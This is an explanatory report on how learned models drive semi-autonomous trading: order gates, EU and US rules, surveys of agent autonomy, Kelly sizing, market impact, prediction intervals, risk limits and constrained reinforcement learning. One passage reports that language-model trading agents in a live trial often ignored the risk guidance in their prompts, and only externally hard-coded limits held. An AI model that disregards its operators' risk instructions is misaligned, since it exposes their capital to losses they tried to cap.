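# Safety and control requirements for semi-autonomous trading systems built on learned predictive models

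## How a learned trading system works and how much it decides

In algorithmic trading, computer programs decide when to buy or sell shares, bonds, currencies and other financial instruments, at what price and in what quantity. Many of these programs now rely on learned models, whose parameters are fitted to data rather than set by a programmer's rules. Learned models include neural networks, language models and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. A trading firm may fit separate models to forecast tomorrow's price, the number of shares that will be traded in the next hour, and the cost of a trade.

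Firms differ in what they let software do with a model's forecasts. In decision support, a person sees the forecast and sets every term of the order. A semi-autonomous system sets some or all of the terms, while people approve its orders, supervise it or can stop it. The difference matters most when the model is wrong. If forecasts feed straight into an order generator, a bad one can become a large position before anyone has looked at it, whereas in decision support it does no harm until a trader acts on it.

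### The market and a worked example

Most shares trade through an order book, a venue's running list of the prices and quantities at which people are willing to buy and sell. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order sets no price and trades immediately against the best orders waiting in the book. The spread is the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller will accept.

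Suppose a trading desk has $100 million of capital and wants to buy a share that costs about $50. About 4 million of these shares, worth $200 million, change hands each day. The highest bid is $49.99 and the lowest offer is $50.01, a spread of two cents. Sellers are offering 3,000 shares at $50.01, another 5,000 at $50.02 and plenty more at $50.03. A market order for 10,000 shares buys everything offered at the first two prices and 2,000 shares at $50.03, for an average of just under $50.02. Traders break large orders into pieces to limit this effect, called market impact, in which an order moves the price against the trader who placed it.

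The share's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily return) is 2%, or about $1. The desk's learned model forecasts a rise of 0.2%, or 10 cents, by tomorrow. If returns follow a bell curve and such forecasts are right on average, the price will still fall on about 46 of every 100 days when the model predicts this rise. So a supervisor can learn almost nothing about the model from one losing trade or even ten.

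A desk that buys the share is long. It gains if the price rises and can lose at most what it paid. If the model had forecast a fall, the desk might have gone short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The desk's possible loss on a short position is unlimited because the price can keep rising.

### From data to fill

A trading system first takes in market prices and volumes, the desk's own holdings and, increasingly, text. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, describes an illustrative currency dealer whose system uses learned models at several points. Language models turn news, central bank data and analyst reports into signals about sentiment and the economy. These models are too slow to use close to the market, so the dealer keeps them several steps away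 from any client or trading venue. A second layer of models turns the signals into price forecasts, compares the dealer's positions with the risk it is willing to take, and estimates what trades will cost. Pricing and execution algorithms, some of which use reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward), then use those estimates.

The share desk's system can be simpler. Its model produces the 0.2% forecast, and a sizing rule converts the forecast into a target position, the number of shares the desk wants to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 100,000 shares. That is $5 million, or 5% of the desk's capital and 2.5% of a normal day's volume. The desk holds none yet, so the parent order, the full quantity to trade, is 100,000 shares.

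An execution algorithm splits the parent order into child orders, which for the desk could mean 250 orders of 400 shares. In its slides, the consultancy iason (2026) lists the algorithm's inputs as the parent order, a time horizon, price limits, the venues it may use and a cap on its share of market volume. The algorithm then decides repeatedly through the day how much to trade, when, where, and whether by limit or market order, and it adjusts as the spread, volume and depth of the order book change. One common method aims for the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP) by trading in proportion to expected volume. If a volume model predicts that 15% of the day's trading will come in the last half-hour, the algorithm holds back 15,000 shares for it.

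Before a child order leaves the firm, it must pass the order gate, which is software outside the learned model that checks the order's price, its size and the position it would create. The gate can reject the order with a hard block, which the trader cannot override, or a soft block, which the trader can. FMSB puts much of its confidence in this separation because a limit that does not depend on the model caps the damage whatever the model predicts. If a data fault turned the 0.2% forecast into 20%, a sizing rule that scales with the forecast would call for 10 million shares, which is two and a half days of the whole market's trading in the stock and five times the desk's capital. A gate that caps the desk's total holding would stop the buying at the cap, even if nobody had yet diagnosed the fault.

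Once an order passes its checks, it goes to a venue. When someone trades against it, the desk receives a fill, a report of the price and quantity traded, which may cover only part of the order. The system updates the position, calculates what remains to be traded and sends more orders. Meanwhile, monitoring software and staff watch holdings, losses, rejected orders and forecast errors. A kill function can cancel every unexecuted order and prevent new ones. The new prices also enter the model's data. Some of the price movement is market impact caused by the desk's own trades, so the next forecast depends partly on the system's recent actions.

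### Where firms put learned models

FMSB sorts current uses of AI in trading into support tools, input modules and system logic. Support tools handle tasks around the trade, and most never interact with the market. They draft research, scan client messages for preferences, or take the details of a request from a chat and fill in a trade ticket.

Input modules supply numbers to a larger system that does the trading by other means, and practitioners told FMSB that this is the most common use. These modules may forecast price or volume, measure liquidity (how easily the market can absorb a trade) or chart trends on a trader's screen. FMSB's example is a VWAP algorithm that takes price and volume forecasts from learned models but uses conventional code to split, schedule and execute the order.

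In the system-logic group, the learned model makes some of the trading decisions, such as choosing the venue, splitting the parent order or managing hedging costs. FMSB notes that firms were already running such systems at scale before the recent advances in AI. It also includes in this group "trading bots" that act on a person's behalf or carry out longer sequences of tasks, though it lists them among uses that range from established to experimental.

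The grouping helps locate a model inside a system, but it is a poor guide to how much people still decide. FMSB describes input modules as one step removed from execution, but they can still determine the direction of a trade. Suppose the forecast in the example changes from a 0.2% rise to a 0.2% fall. If fixed rules turn forecasts into orders without waiting for a person, the desk switches from buying to selling. A model that only shows the same forecast on a trader's screen is also an input module, but the trader decides whether to buy or sell.

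FMSB also argues that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task rather than from the technique. That seems mostly right, since a plain regression that sizes positions can lose far more money than a language model that summarises research. But technique does affect how well people can check the work. FMSB concedes that it may be impossible to trace an advanced model's output back to particular inputs, and proposes relying more on output monitoring and independent controls.

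### The legal line

European regulators instead ask whether software set any term of the order. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision across the EU, explains how it reads MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. Trading is algorithmic under MiFID II when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, such as whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as the execution is not algorithmic either. An order router falls within it only if it changes terms of the order other than the venue.

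Applied to the desk's 100,000 shares, ESMA's reading gives these results:

| Arrangement | What the trader decides | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|---|
| The model displays the forecast and the trader types in a limit order | Every term | No |
| The model displays the forecast and the trader gives a parent order to a VWAP algorithm | Whether to buy, and how many | Yes: the algorithm sets the size and timing of child orders |
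| Software proposes 100,000 shares at up to $50.05 and the trader approves | Whether to release the order | Yes |
| Software sizes, splits and sends the orders while the trader watches | Whether to intervene | Yes |

The third row is the contentious one. MiFID II uses the phrase "limited or no human intervention", and a firm whose traders approve every order could argue that this does not describe its trading. ESMA rejects that argument because an algorithm still determined the order's terms. It also counts machine-learning strategies as algorithmic trading if they influence an order's terms without taking part in execution, which includes many of FMSB's input modules. ESMA's briefing is not binding, so a court could read the phrase more narrowly. Relying on that would be risky, since ESMA encourages national regulators to use the briefing in authorisations and inspections.

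The legal threshold for algorithmic trading is low, and ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays. A trader who uses a VWAP algorithm for one order and a firm whose software runs unattended all day are both engaged in algorithmic trading, so the legal label is a poor guide to a system's autonomy. The label does bring a set of duties into force. The EU's AI Act adds little to these duties for now because AI-based algorithmic trading is not on its list of high-risk uses, though the list is subject to annual review.

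RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets organisational requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm, including testing, order checks and monitoring. UK law includes its own version, according to *MiFID RTS 6*, a glossary entry from the UK markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers with market access, whether a person or a program composed the order. It requires controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear erroneous, as the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains. For US banks, the supervisory guidance SR 26-2 covers model risk, which is the risk of loss from wrong or misused models.

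### How much autonomy firms grant now

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. Its questions about autonomy concern AI agents, which usually means software that plans and carries out a series of steps, often built on a language model. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents to the full survey use agents for decision support, 46% have agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% have agents with conditional autonomy, meaning that certain actions need a person's approval. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy, which can start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% foresaw agents carrying out trades, starting payments or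 doing similarly sensitive work.

These percentages come from few firms. The survey drew 196 responses, but only 105 firms completed the full version with the detailed questions on agents, so 2% is about two firms and 9% about nine. The firms reported on themselves. They also included insurers and other companies that may trade very little, so the result is a weak guide to what specialist trading firms do.

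CIO Dive cites a quite different count from a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That would be about 58% of all the firms. Much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys define "autonomy", since an agent that files documents under preset rules could count in one survey and fall well short of "broad autonomy" in the other. Neither the 58% nor the 80% is a measure of trading.

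The reports agree more closely about trading. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), cites a Financial Times story of 13 November reporting that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, also judged in November that the use of agents in systemically important functions remains limited. Traders who spoke to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, expect to keep their jobs for a while, though they have a personal stake in the question.

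Learned models do influence live orders. FMSB reports that conventional machine learning in routers and order-splitting systems already sets terms of orders at scale, though people supervise these systems and can interrupt them. A gradient-boosted tree in an order router probably would not count as an "AI agent" in the UK survey, and a bank that forbids AI to decide trades may well use one. Language models have a more limited role. In February FMSB understood that firms were not using generative AI in direct trading applications, and the currency dealer it describes uses language models only to produce signals. FMSB drew its evidence from its own members, who have an interest in showing that their existing controls are adequate. The October survey is consistent with FMSB's observations on the narrower question of who makes the decisions.

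## Turning a forecast into a position

In the worked example, a sizing rule turned a forecast rise of 0.2% into a target of 100,000 shares. By a standard estimate of trading costs, buying that many shares would lose money on average even if the forecast were exactly right. The purchase would push the price up by more than the 10 cents a share the desk hopes to gain.

The desk needs more than a return forecast to size a trade. It also has to predict volatility, which determines how much it could lose by tomorrow, and volume, which determines how easily the market can absorb the order. A cost model then uses volatility, volume and order size to estimate market impact. An error in any of these estimates can spoil a trade even if the return model got the direction right.

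### The Kelly rule

The best-known rule for sizing a position comes from a gambling problem. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips on even-money bets over an unreliable wire. Staking everything each time maximises the gambler's average wealth, but one wrong tip loses it all. Kelly instead chose the stake that maximises the long-run growth rate of capital, which is 20% of capital on each bet if the tips are right 60% of the time.

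A share can rise or fall by any amount, so it needs a different formula, which Thorp (2006) derived in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. If a trader puts a fraction f of capital into an asset with expected return m and variance s², capital grows by about fm − f²s²/2 per period, ignoring interest on cash. The gain rises in proportion to f while the penalty for volatility rises with f², so growth peaks at f = m/s². *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that Robert Merton had reached the same ratio in 1969 for an investor with logarithmic utility.

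For the desk, the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004, and 0.002 divided by 0.0004 is 5. The rule therefore gives a position of five times the desk's capital, which is $500 million or 10 million shares. With that position, an ordinary 2% fall would cost the desk 10% of its capital, and a 20% fall would cost all of it. Thorp's derivation assumes that prices never jump, that the trader can adjust the position continuously and that trading is free. For an order this large, the assumption of free trading is the most obviously wrong.

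The rule also assumes that the forecast is correct. Thorp shows that a trader who bets c times the Kelly fraction gets c(2 − c) times the maximum growth rate. Betting half the Kelly fraction gives three-quarters of the maximum growth with half the volatility, and betting double gives zero growth. If the true expected rise is 0.1%, the Kelly bet is 2.5 times capital, so a desk that still bets 5 times capital has zero expected growth.

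*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives the best share of the Kelly bet as s²/(s² + τ²), where s² is now the variance of true expected returns across the strategies a researcher might find and τ² is the variance of the estimation error, both measured relative to volatility. If the two variances are equal, the trader should bet half Kelly, and full Kelly has no expected growth. A Bayesian forecaster uses the same factor to shrink an estimate towards zero. A desk that shrinks its forecasts this way and then halves its bets for the same reason corrects for estimation error twice.

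Estimation errors of this size are easy to make. With daily noise of 2%, the desk would need about 400 such forecasts to show at two standard errors that their average return differs from zero, and about 1,600 to distinguish an average of 0.2% from one of 0.1%. Forecasting many shares at once shortens the wait, but not in proportion to the number of shares, because shares tend to move together. Overfitted backtests make the problem worse by inflating the forecasts.

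### The cost of moving the price

Traders commonly estimate impact with a square-root formula:

price impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. The trader pays that larger increase on four times as many shares, so the price move costs eight times as much in total.

Early studies of US shares, including a 2005 Citigroup study by Robert Almgren and colleagues, used orders that brokers or exchanges had labelled. The most complete test is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), which followed every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019 to test whether the exponent is one half everywhere or varies between markets. Its 2,299 stock-level estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated data with an exponent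 of exactly one half gave nearly the same average and spread, so sampling noise explains most of the variation, at least in Tokyo.

The constant c is much less certain. It averaged 0.842 when Sato and Kanazawa estimated it stock by stock and 1.501 when they estimated it trader by trader. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for the difficulty of telling traders' orders apart in anonymous data. Vasaikar estimated the exponent at 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.66, so the Apple data alone are weak evidence for a square root.

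If c is 1 and only the cost of buying counts, the desk's expected profit is the order's value multiplied by the difference between the forecast return and the impact. Profit is highest when the impact equals two-thirds of the forecast return, which here is 0.133%. The order is then about 17,800 shares, or $0.9 million, which is less than a fifth of the original target and less than 0.2% of the Kelly position.

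| Shares bought | Expected profit if the true expected rise is 0.2% | Expected profit if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | $300 | $70 |
| 17,800 | $590 | −$300 |
| 100,000 | −$5,800 | −$10,800 |
| 10 million (Kelly) | −$14.8 million | −$15.3 million |

The figures for 10 million shares apply the formula far beyond a normal day's trading, so they indicate only the scale of the loss. Comparing the two smaller orders is more useful. Halving the expected rise halves the Kelly position but cuts the best size after impact to a quarter, about 4,400 shares, because that size depends on the square of the forecast. A desk that buys 17,800 shares on a forecast twice as high as it should be loses money on average, even though it got the direction right.

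Even the best order, a $0.9 million position, has an expected profit of only $590, and it typically gains or loses about $18,000 in a day. The strategy therefore has to make many trades whose errors are mostly unrelated. This is one reason firms set loss limits for the whole portfolio as well as sizing each trade.

The best size also depends heavily on c. It would be about 154,000 shares with Vasaikar's corrected constant and 7,900 with the Tokyo average by trader. The original 100,000-share order would make money if c were below about 0.63. The desk also has to sell tomorrow, and if selling cost as much again, the best size would fall to 4,400 shares even with a correct forecast. But charging the full impact to every share is pessimistic, because the early child orders fill before the price has moved far. Given this uncertainty, a desk should estimate the constant from its own fills rather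 than take one from a paper.

Many published studies of trading agents built on language models may leave out transaction costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to September 2026, found that only 47 of 80 studies that tested agents' trades in a market or simulation reported explicit transaction costs. Profits in the other 33 could disappear once these costs were deducted.

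### Forecast intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. If the desk's returns follow a bell curve, the 90% interval for tomorrow runs from about −3.1% to +3.5%. The interval helps the desk decide how large a loss it must be able to bear, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether to trade, since almost any daily interval for a share includes zero. Whether to trade depends on the uncertainty in the expected return, which is harder to estimate because nobody observes an expected return.

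Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors, without assuming those errors follow a bell curve. *ARTEMIS* (2026), a paper on a market forecasting model, sets out the basic method. The forecaster runs the model on data it was not trained on and ranks the errors by size. With 99 past errors and a 90% target, the forecaster takes the 90th smallest error. The interval runs from the new forecast minus that error to the forecast plus that error.

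The method comes with a guarantee if past and future data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the intervals will be wide.

Drift breaks the guarantee because new errors no longer resemble old ones. If volatility doubles, the next errors will cluster near the top of the ranking and fall outside the interval too often. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports a simulation in which a sudden shift in a series' average cut the basic method's coverage from 90% to about 84%, while several adaptive methods stayed close to 90%.

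One of these, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts its allowed miss rate after each outcome. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, start with a rate of 10%. They lower it by 0.45 percentage points after a miss, which widens the next interval, and raise it by 0.05 points after a hit. The adjustments balance when one forecast in ten misses. The method controls average coverage over a long period, but misses can still cluster.

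Han and Lin found this in market data from 2012 to 2025. They forecast the next day's price range, the gap between a security's high and low, for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large US stocks, and built the intervals from the latest 250 errors. Overall coverage was 90.0% for both groups. On the 156 days that followed a reading of 30 or more on the VIX, an index of expected US share volatility, coverage was 75.8% for the funds and 77.6% for the stocks. Without the adaptive step, coverage on those days would have been lower, at 69.9% and 72.7%.

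Coverage fell short on turbulent days because calm days had pushed the errors from earlier turbulent periods out of the method's memory. When Han and Lin kept all the old errors from similar conditions, coverage on turbulent days returned to about 90%, but the intervals became more than 50% wider. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the turbulent days came from only 13 episodes, which the funds and stocks shared. It is still large enough that a firm should ask for coverage on turbulent days separately, since overall coverage can be 90% even if the intervals fail when losses are likely to be largest.

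Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, found a similar pattern in forecasts of daily losses on US shares from 2018 to 2024. Losses should have exceeded the bound set by a gradient-boosted tree model on 1% of days, but they exceeded it on 4.05%. Adaptive conformal inference cut that rate to 1.14% but nearly doubled the average bound, from 1.98% to 3.79%. With a simpler model that adjusted slowly, losses still exceeded the adaptive bound on 2.29% of days in the most volatile fifth of the sample. Schmitt attributes this to feedback that widens the bound only after losses have exceeded it.

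### Deciding not to trade

The simplest reason not to trade is cost. Even a tiny market order costs half the spread, which is one cent a share in the example, or 0.02% of the price. The square-root formula omits this cost and puts the impact of a tiny order close to zero, so a desk that relied on it alone would find some size worth trading however weak the forecast. The desk should skip any trade whose forecast gain does not cover the spread and fees on both the purchase and the sale, with a margin for forecast error.

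It is harder to know when to stop trusting the model altogether. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, studied a gradient-boosted tree model that ranked up to 100 AI-linked US shares. A second model estimated how wrong each ranking was likely to be. These estimates helped identify the riskier individual forecasts, but their average across all the shares was barely better than chance at identifying days when the whole strategy would fail.

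An uncertainty score is computed from the model's inputs. If the relation between inputs and returns changes while the inputs look the same as before, nothing causes the score to change. Sanderink proves that no combination of such scores can beat chance in this case. Only realised returns can reveal the problem, and the full result of a 20-day forecast isn't known until 20 trading days later.

Sanderink therefore built a gate that stops trading when the model's recent rankings have done badly. In a simulation covering 2016 to 2025, the gate kept the strategy out of the market on 47% of days. The full policy, which also trimmed the most uncertain positions, had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 1.877, against 2.730 for the strategy without a gate. The worst loss during crises fell only from 7.4% to 6.7%. On these figures, the smaller loss does not justify the lower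 Sharpe ratio, although the simulation may not contain the kind of failure that a firm would want the gate for.

Interval widths did no better as a trading signal. Sanderink's basic conformal intervals covered 90% of outcomes overall, but coverage differed by about 20 percentage points between the most and least uncertain forecasts. Rescaling the intervals closed most of this gap, but none of the eight uncertainty-based trading rules Sanderink then built produced a clear improvement. Better intervals can therefore make a risk report more accurate without making the strategy more profitable.

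### From belief to trade in prediction markets

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., July 2026) isolates the effect of how trades are selected and sized by holding the forecasts fixed. It examines Raven-Agent, a trading agent built on a language model. The agent trades on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A contract's price is roughly the market's probability for the event, and the agent looks for contracts where its own probability is higher.

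The researchers took forecasts and prices saved from the agent's live runs and replayed them under five trading rules. They valued unresolved contracts at market prices.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Buy whenever the agent's probability exceeds the price, $10 each | 58 | −10.7% |
| Make the same trades, with stakes proportional to the gap | 58 | −55.5% |
| Buy only if the gap exceeds five percentage points, $10 each | 48 | −9.3% |
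| Apply Raven-Agent's filters and risk checks, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% |
| Apply the same filters and checks, with stakes based on a quarter of the Kelly bet | 42 | +15.9% |

The filters removed trades with stale data, low confidence, thin liquidity or too much exposure to one event. Under the quarter-Kelly rule, stakes still grew with the gap between the agent's probability and the price. In one archived trade, the agent put an 82% chance on crude oil staying below $100, while the market price implied 34.6%. Full Kelly would have staked 72.5% of capital, and quarter Kelly staked 18.1%. A gap that wide may be a rare opportunity or a bad mistake by the agent. The 55.5% loss suggests that the widest gaps in this archive were often mistakes.

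The forecasts were poor in every case. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Even the 42 trades that passed the filters scored 0.258. One rule still made money from them, which is possible because a Brier score counts every forecast equally, while profit depends on the price paid and the amount staked. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) argues on theoretical grounds that a model's profit depends on how closely its errors follow the market's, so a less accurate model can earn more if its errors are different.

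Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Jang and colleagues in which training an agent for accuracy improved its predictions but worsened its returns. The most accurate agent lost 14.8%.

The +15.9% return, $131 on $820 of stakes, is weak evidence that Raven-Agent's own rules work. Its 95% interval of 3.8% to 30.0% comes from resampling individual trades, which understates the uncertainty if related contracts win and lose together. A larger replay of 132 trades returned 5.9%, with an interval that included zero. That replay used fixed $10 stakes, so it did not test the Kelly sizing. The researchers also did not try stakes proportional to the gap on the 42 filtered trades, which would have helped separate the effect of the filters from that of the sizing rule.

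The finding that returns differed widely on identical forecasts is better supported, since the interval for proportional stakes lay entirely below zero. A share-trading firm could run the same kind of replay on its own saved forecasts, with realistic impact costs, before letting software set order sizes. Wang and colleagues also cite a live trial called Prediction Arena, in which six language models each traded $10,000 for 57 days and set their own position sizes. All six lost between 16% and 31%. They often failed to follow the risk guidance in their prompts, and only the limits hard-coded outside the models held.

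## Setting risk limits and training a strategy to respect them

Suppose the desk holds long positions in 200 different shares, each like the best position in the worked example, worth $0.9 million with a daily standard deviation of $18,000. Together they total $180 million against the desk's $100 million of capital. How much the desk could lose tomorrow depends mainly on whether the shares fall together, which sizing each trade well does not control.

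### Measures of risk

A firm starts from the total loss it could bear and gives each desk a share, which the desk divides among its strategies. Nobody can observe tomorrow's loss, so firms set the limits on quantities they can compute today. In the table, v is the market value of a position (negative for a short) and abs(v) is its absolute value. The figures for value at risk and expected shortfall assume that returns are normally distributed and ignore expected profit.

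| Measure | Formula | If the 200 returns are independent | If every pair has a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross exposure | Sum of abs(v) | $180 million | $180 million |
| Net exposure | Sum of v | $180 million | $180 million |
| Concentration | Largest abs(v) ÷ capital | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 99% one-day value at risk | The loss that the desk exceeds on 1% of days | $0.6 million | $4.6 million |
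| 99% one-day expected shortfall | The average loss on the worst 1% of days | $0.7 million | $5.3 million |
| Drawdown | (Peak capital − current capital) ÷ peak capital | 0% until the desk loses money | 0% until the desk loses money |

Gross exposure counts a dollar in a quiet utility the same as a dollar in a volatile biotech firm, and it ignores hedging. Net exposure accounts for hedging but sometimes overstates how much it reduces risk. If the desk were long 100 bank stocks and short 100 utility stocks, its net exposure would be zero, but its value at risk would still be $4.6 million, assuming a correlation of 0.6 within each group and none between them.

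A concentration limit caps each position separately, so it does not limit the combined size of positions that depend on the same thing. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the live trial of language-model agents described earlier, capped each position at 15% of the account. One agent's account still fell 8.99% in one session, from $10,196 to $9,279, when several correlated positions settled against it. A cap on total exposure to one event, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would limit some of these correlated groups.

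The 99% value at risk is the loss at which the worst 1% of days begins, but it doesn't measure how bad those days are. A strategy that sells insurance against crashes might earn a little on most days and have a 0.7% chance each day of losing $10 million. Its value at risk is about zero because the big loss is rarer than 1%, while its expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of days, is about $7 million. Training a policy for profit with only a value-at-risk limit would reward trades like this. Expected shortfall accounts for the size of these losses but is hard to estimate, since a year of daily data contains only two or three days in the worst 1%.

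Drawdown can be calculated without a forecast, but it measures only losses the desk has already taken. Wang and colleagues' agent stops opening new positions once drawdown passes a threshold, but its existing positions can still lose money. A 5% drawdown limit on the desk would allow a loss of $5 million, and the desk could lose nearly that much in one bad day at a correlation of 0.3.

### When correlations change

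For equal positions whose returns all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the portfolio's standard deviation is

$18,000 × √(200 × (1 + 199ρ))

With ρ at zero, the portfolio's standard deviation is about $255,000. Only 1% of outcomes on a bell curve lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so value at risk is about $0.6 million. With ρ at 0.3, the standard deviation is $1.98 million and value at risk is $4.6 million, even though the desk has not traded and its exposure and concentration are unchanged. At that correlation, 200 positions diversify the portfolio about as well as three independent ones.

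Small errors in the correlation matter too. If the average correlation between shares is 0.02 instead of zero, value at risk more than doubles, to $1.3 million. With 200 shares there are 19,900 pairwise correlations to estimate, usually from recent data, which may come entirely from a calm market.

Suppose the desk has a value-at-risk limit of $1 million and the correlations in its recent data are zero. It could enlarge every position by two-thirds and stay within the limit. If correlations then rose to 0.3, its value at risk would be about $7.7 million. Even with the original positions, the desk would have to sell 78% of the portfolio, about $141 million, to get back to $1 million. A limit based on recent correlations therefore permits the largest positions just before they become dangerous, then forces the desk to sell, probably while prices are falling. Han and Lin's prediction intervals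 had a similar weakness after calm periods.

Firms can reduce this problem by computing value at risk a second time with a correlation fixed in advance, such as 0.3, and applying the limit to the higher of the two figures. They can also cap gross exposure in dollars. Both rules cost money in calm periods because they keep positions smaller than a limit based only on recent data would allow.

The same issue arises when a firm divides its limit among desks. If four desks each have a value at risk of $5 million and their results are independent, the firm's total is $10 million. If they all lose together, the total is $20 million. A firm that wants to stay within $10 million in both cases can give each desk a limit of only $2.5 million.

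### Three ways to train a policy under a limit

A policy is the rule that turns forecasts, prices and current holdings into trades. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters, usually in a simulator or on past data, to raise its average reward. A developer can add a risk limit by penalising breaches, constraining the policy's average behaviour, or correcting each trade the policy proposes.

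To compare these methods, suppose the forecast for one share is 0.1% on half of days and 0.3% on the other half, and the firm wants to keep the position within $0.5 million. Under the square-root cost formula with a constant of 1, the most profitable position is $0.22 million when the forecast is 0.1% and $2.0 million when it is 0.3%.

**Penalty.** The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for every dollar of the position above the $0.5 million cap, then trains as usual. A penalty of 0.15% is just enough to hold the position at the cap when the forecast is 0.3%, but the policy will still exceed the cap whenever the forecast is high enough.

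**Lagrange multiplier.** Here the developer states the limit as a constraint. In a Markov decision process, the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action taken. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost that the policy must keep within a budget:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

In the example the cost is the size of the position and d is $0.5 million. Training replaces the constraint with a charge λ, the Lagrange multiplier, on each dollar held, and finds the right charge by repeating a few steps:

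1. Run the policy and record its average reward and average cost.
2. Adjust the policy to raise reward − λ × cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost is above d, or lower it (but never below zero) if the cost is below d.

With λ at zero, the average position is $1.11 million, above the $0.5 million limit, so training raises λ. The average is still too high at $0.72 million when λ is 0.05%, but falls to $0.44 million, lower than necessary, when λ is 0.1%. Training converges to a λ of 0.088%, where the average is exactly $0.5 million.

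**Projection** lets the policy propose any position, then uses separate code to replace the proposal with the nearest permitted one. If the limit on a single share is $0.5 million, the code cuts any larger position to $0.5 million. For several shares, the code finds the permitted portfolio with the smallest sum of squared changes. For example, if a policy proposes $8 million of one share and $6 million of another under a gross cap of $10 million, the code reduces them to $6 million and $4 million.

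The table shows the positions each method gives if training finds the best policy exactly. The last two forecasts did not occur in training, and the 20% forecast is the data fault from the first section.

| Forecast | No limit | Penalty | Multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.22 million | $0.22 million | $0.003 million | $0.22 million |
| 0.3% | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
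| 0.5% | $5.6 million | $2.7 million | $3.8 million | $0.5 million |
| 20% (data fault) | $8.9 billion | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion | $0.5 million |

The policy trained with the multiplier satisfies its average limit even though it holds twice the intended cap on every strong day, because it holds almost nothing on weak days. Using its exposure when the forecast is strongest earns it about $790 a day on average, against $540 with projection, so a firm that cares about average exposure should prefer the multiplier. But if strong forecasts rose to 80% of days, the same policy would hold $0.8 million on average and exceed the average limit as well.

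### What the guarantees cover

The constraint in a constrained Markov decision process holds on average, for the market in the training data, once training has converged. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes algorithms that improve on the basic method. Constrained Policy Optimization, for example, is designed to satisfy the constraint at every training update rather than only at the end, but the constraint still applies to an average.

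Developers can instead constrain expected shortfall, usually called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in machine learning. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) sets out the method for walking robots, and the mathematics is the same for trading. Training adjusts the policy, the multiplier and a threshold that separates the worst outcomes from the rest. Only outcomes beyond the threshold add to the penalty, so the policy learns about the limit from a small share of its experience. Some versions need less data because they assume that losses follow a bell curve. The robot-navigation paper warns that this assumption can fail when extreme outcomes are common, as they are in markets. If the simulator contains no day on which correlations jump, a policy can also meet its shortfall limit in training and break it on the first such day in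 live trading.

Random exploration can also break risk limits. *Dynamic mean-variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets* (2026) trains a policy that must never sell short. The policy draws its trades at random while it learns, and individual draws may break the rule even though their average obeys it, so the method executes the average. A firm that deployed the random version by mistake would lose the protection against short selling.

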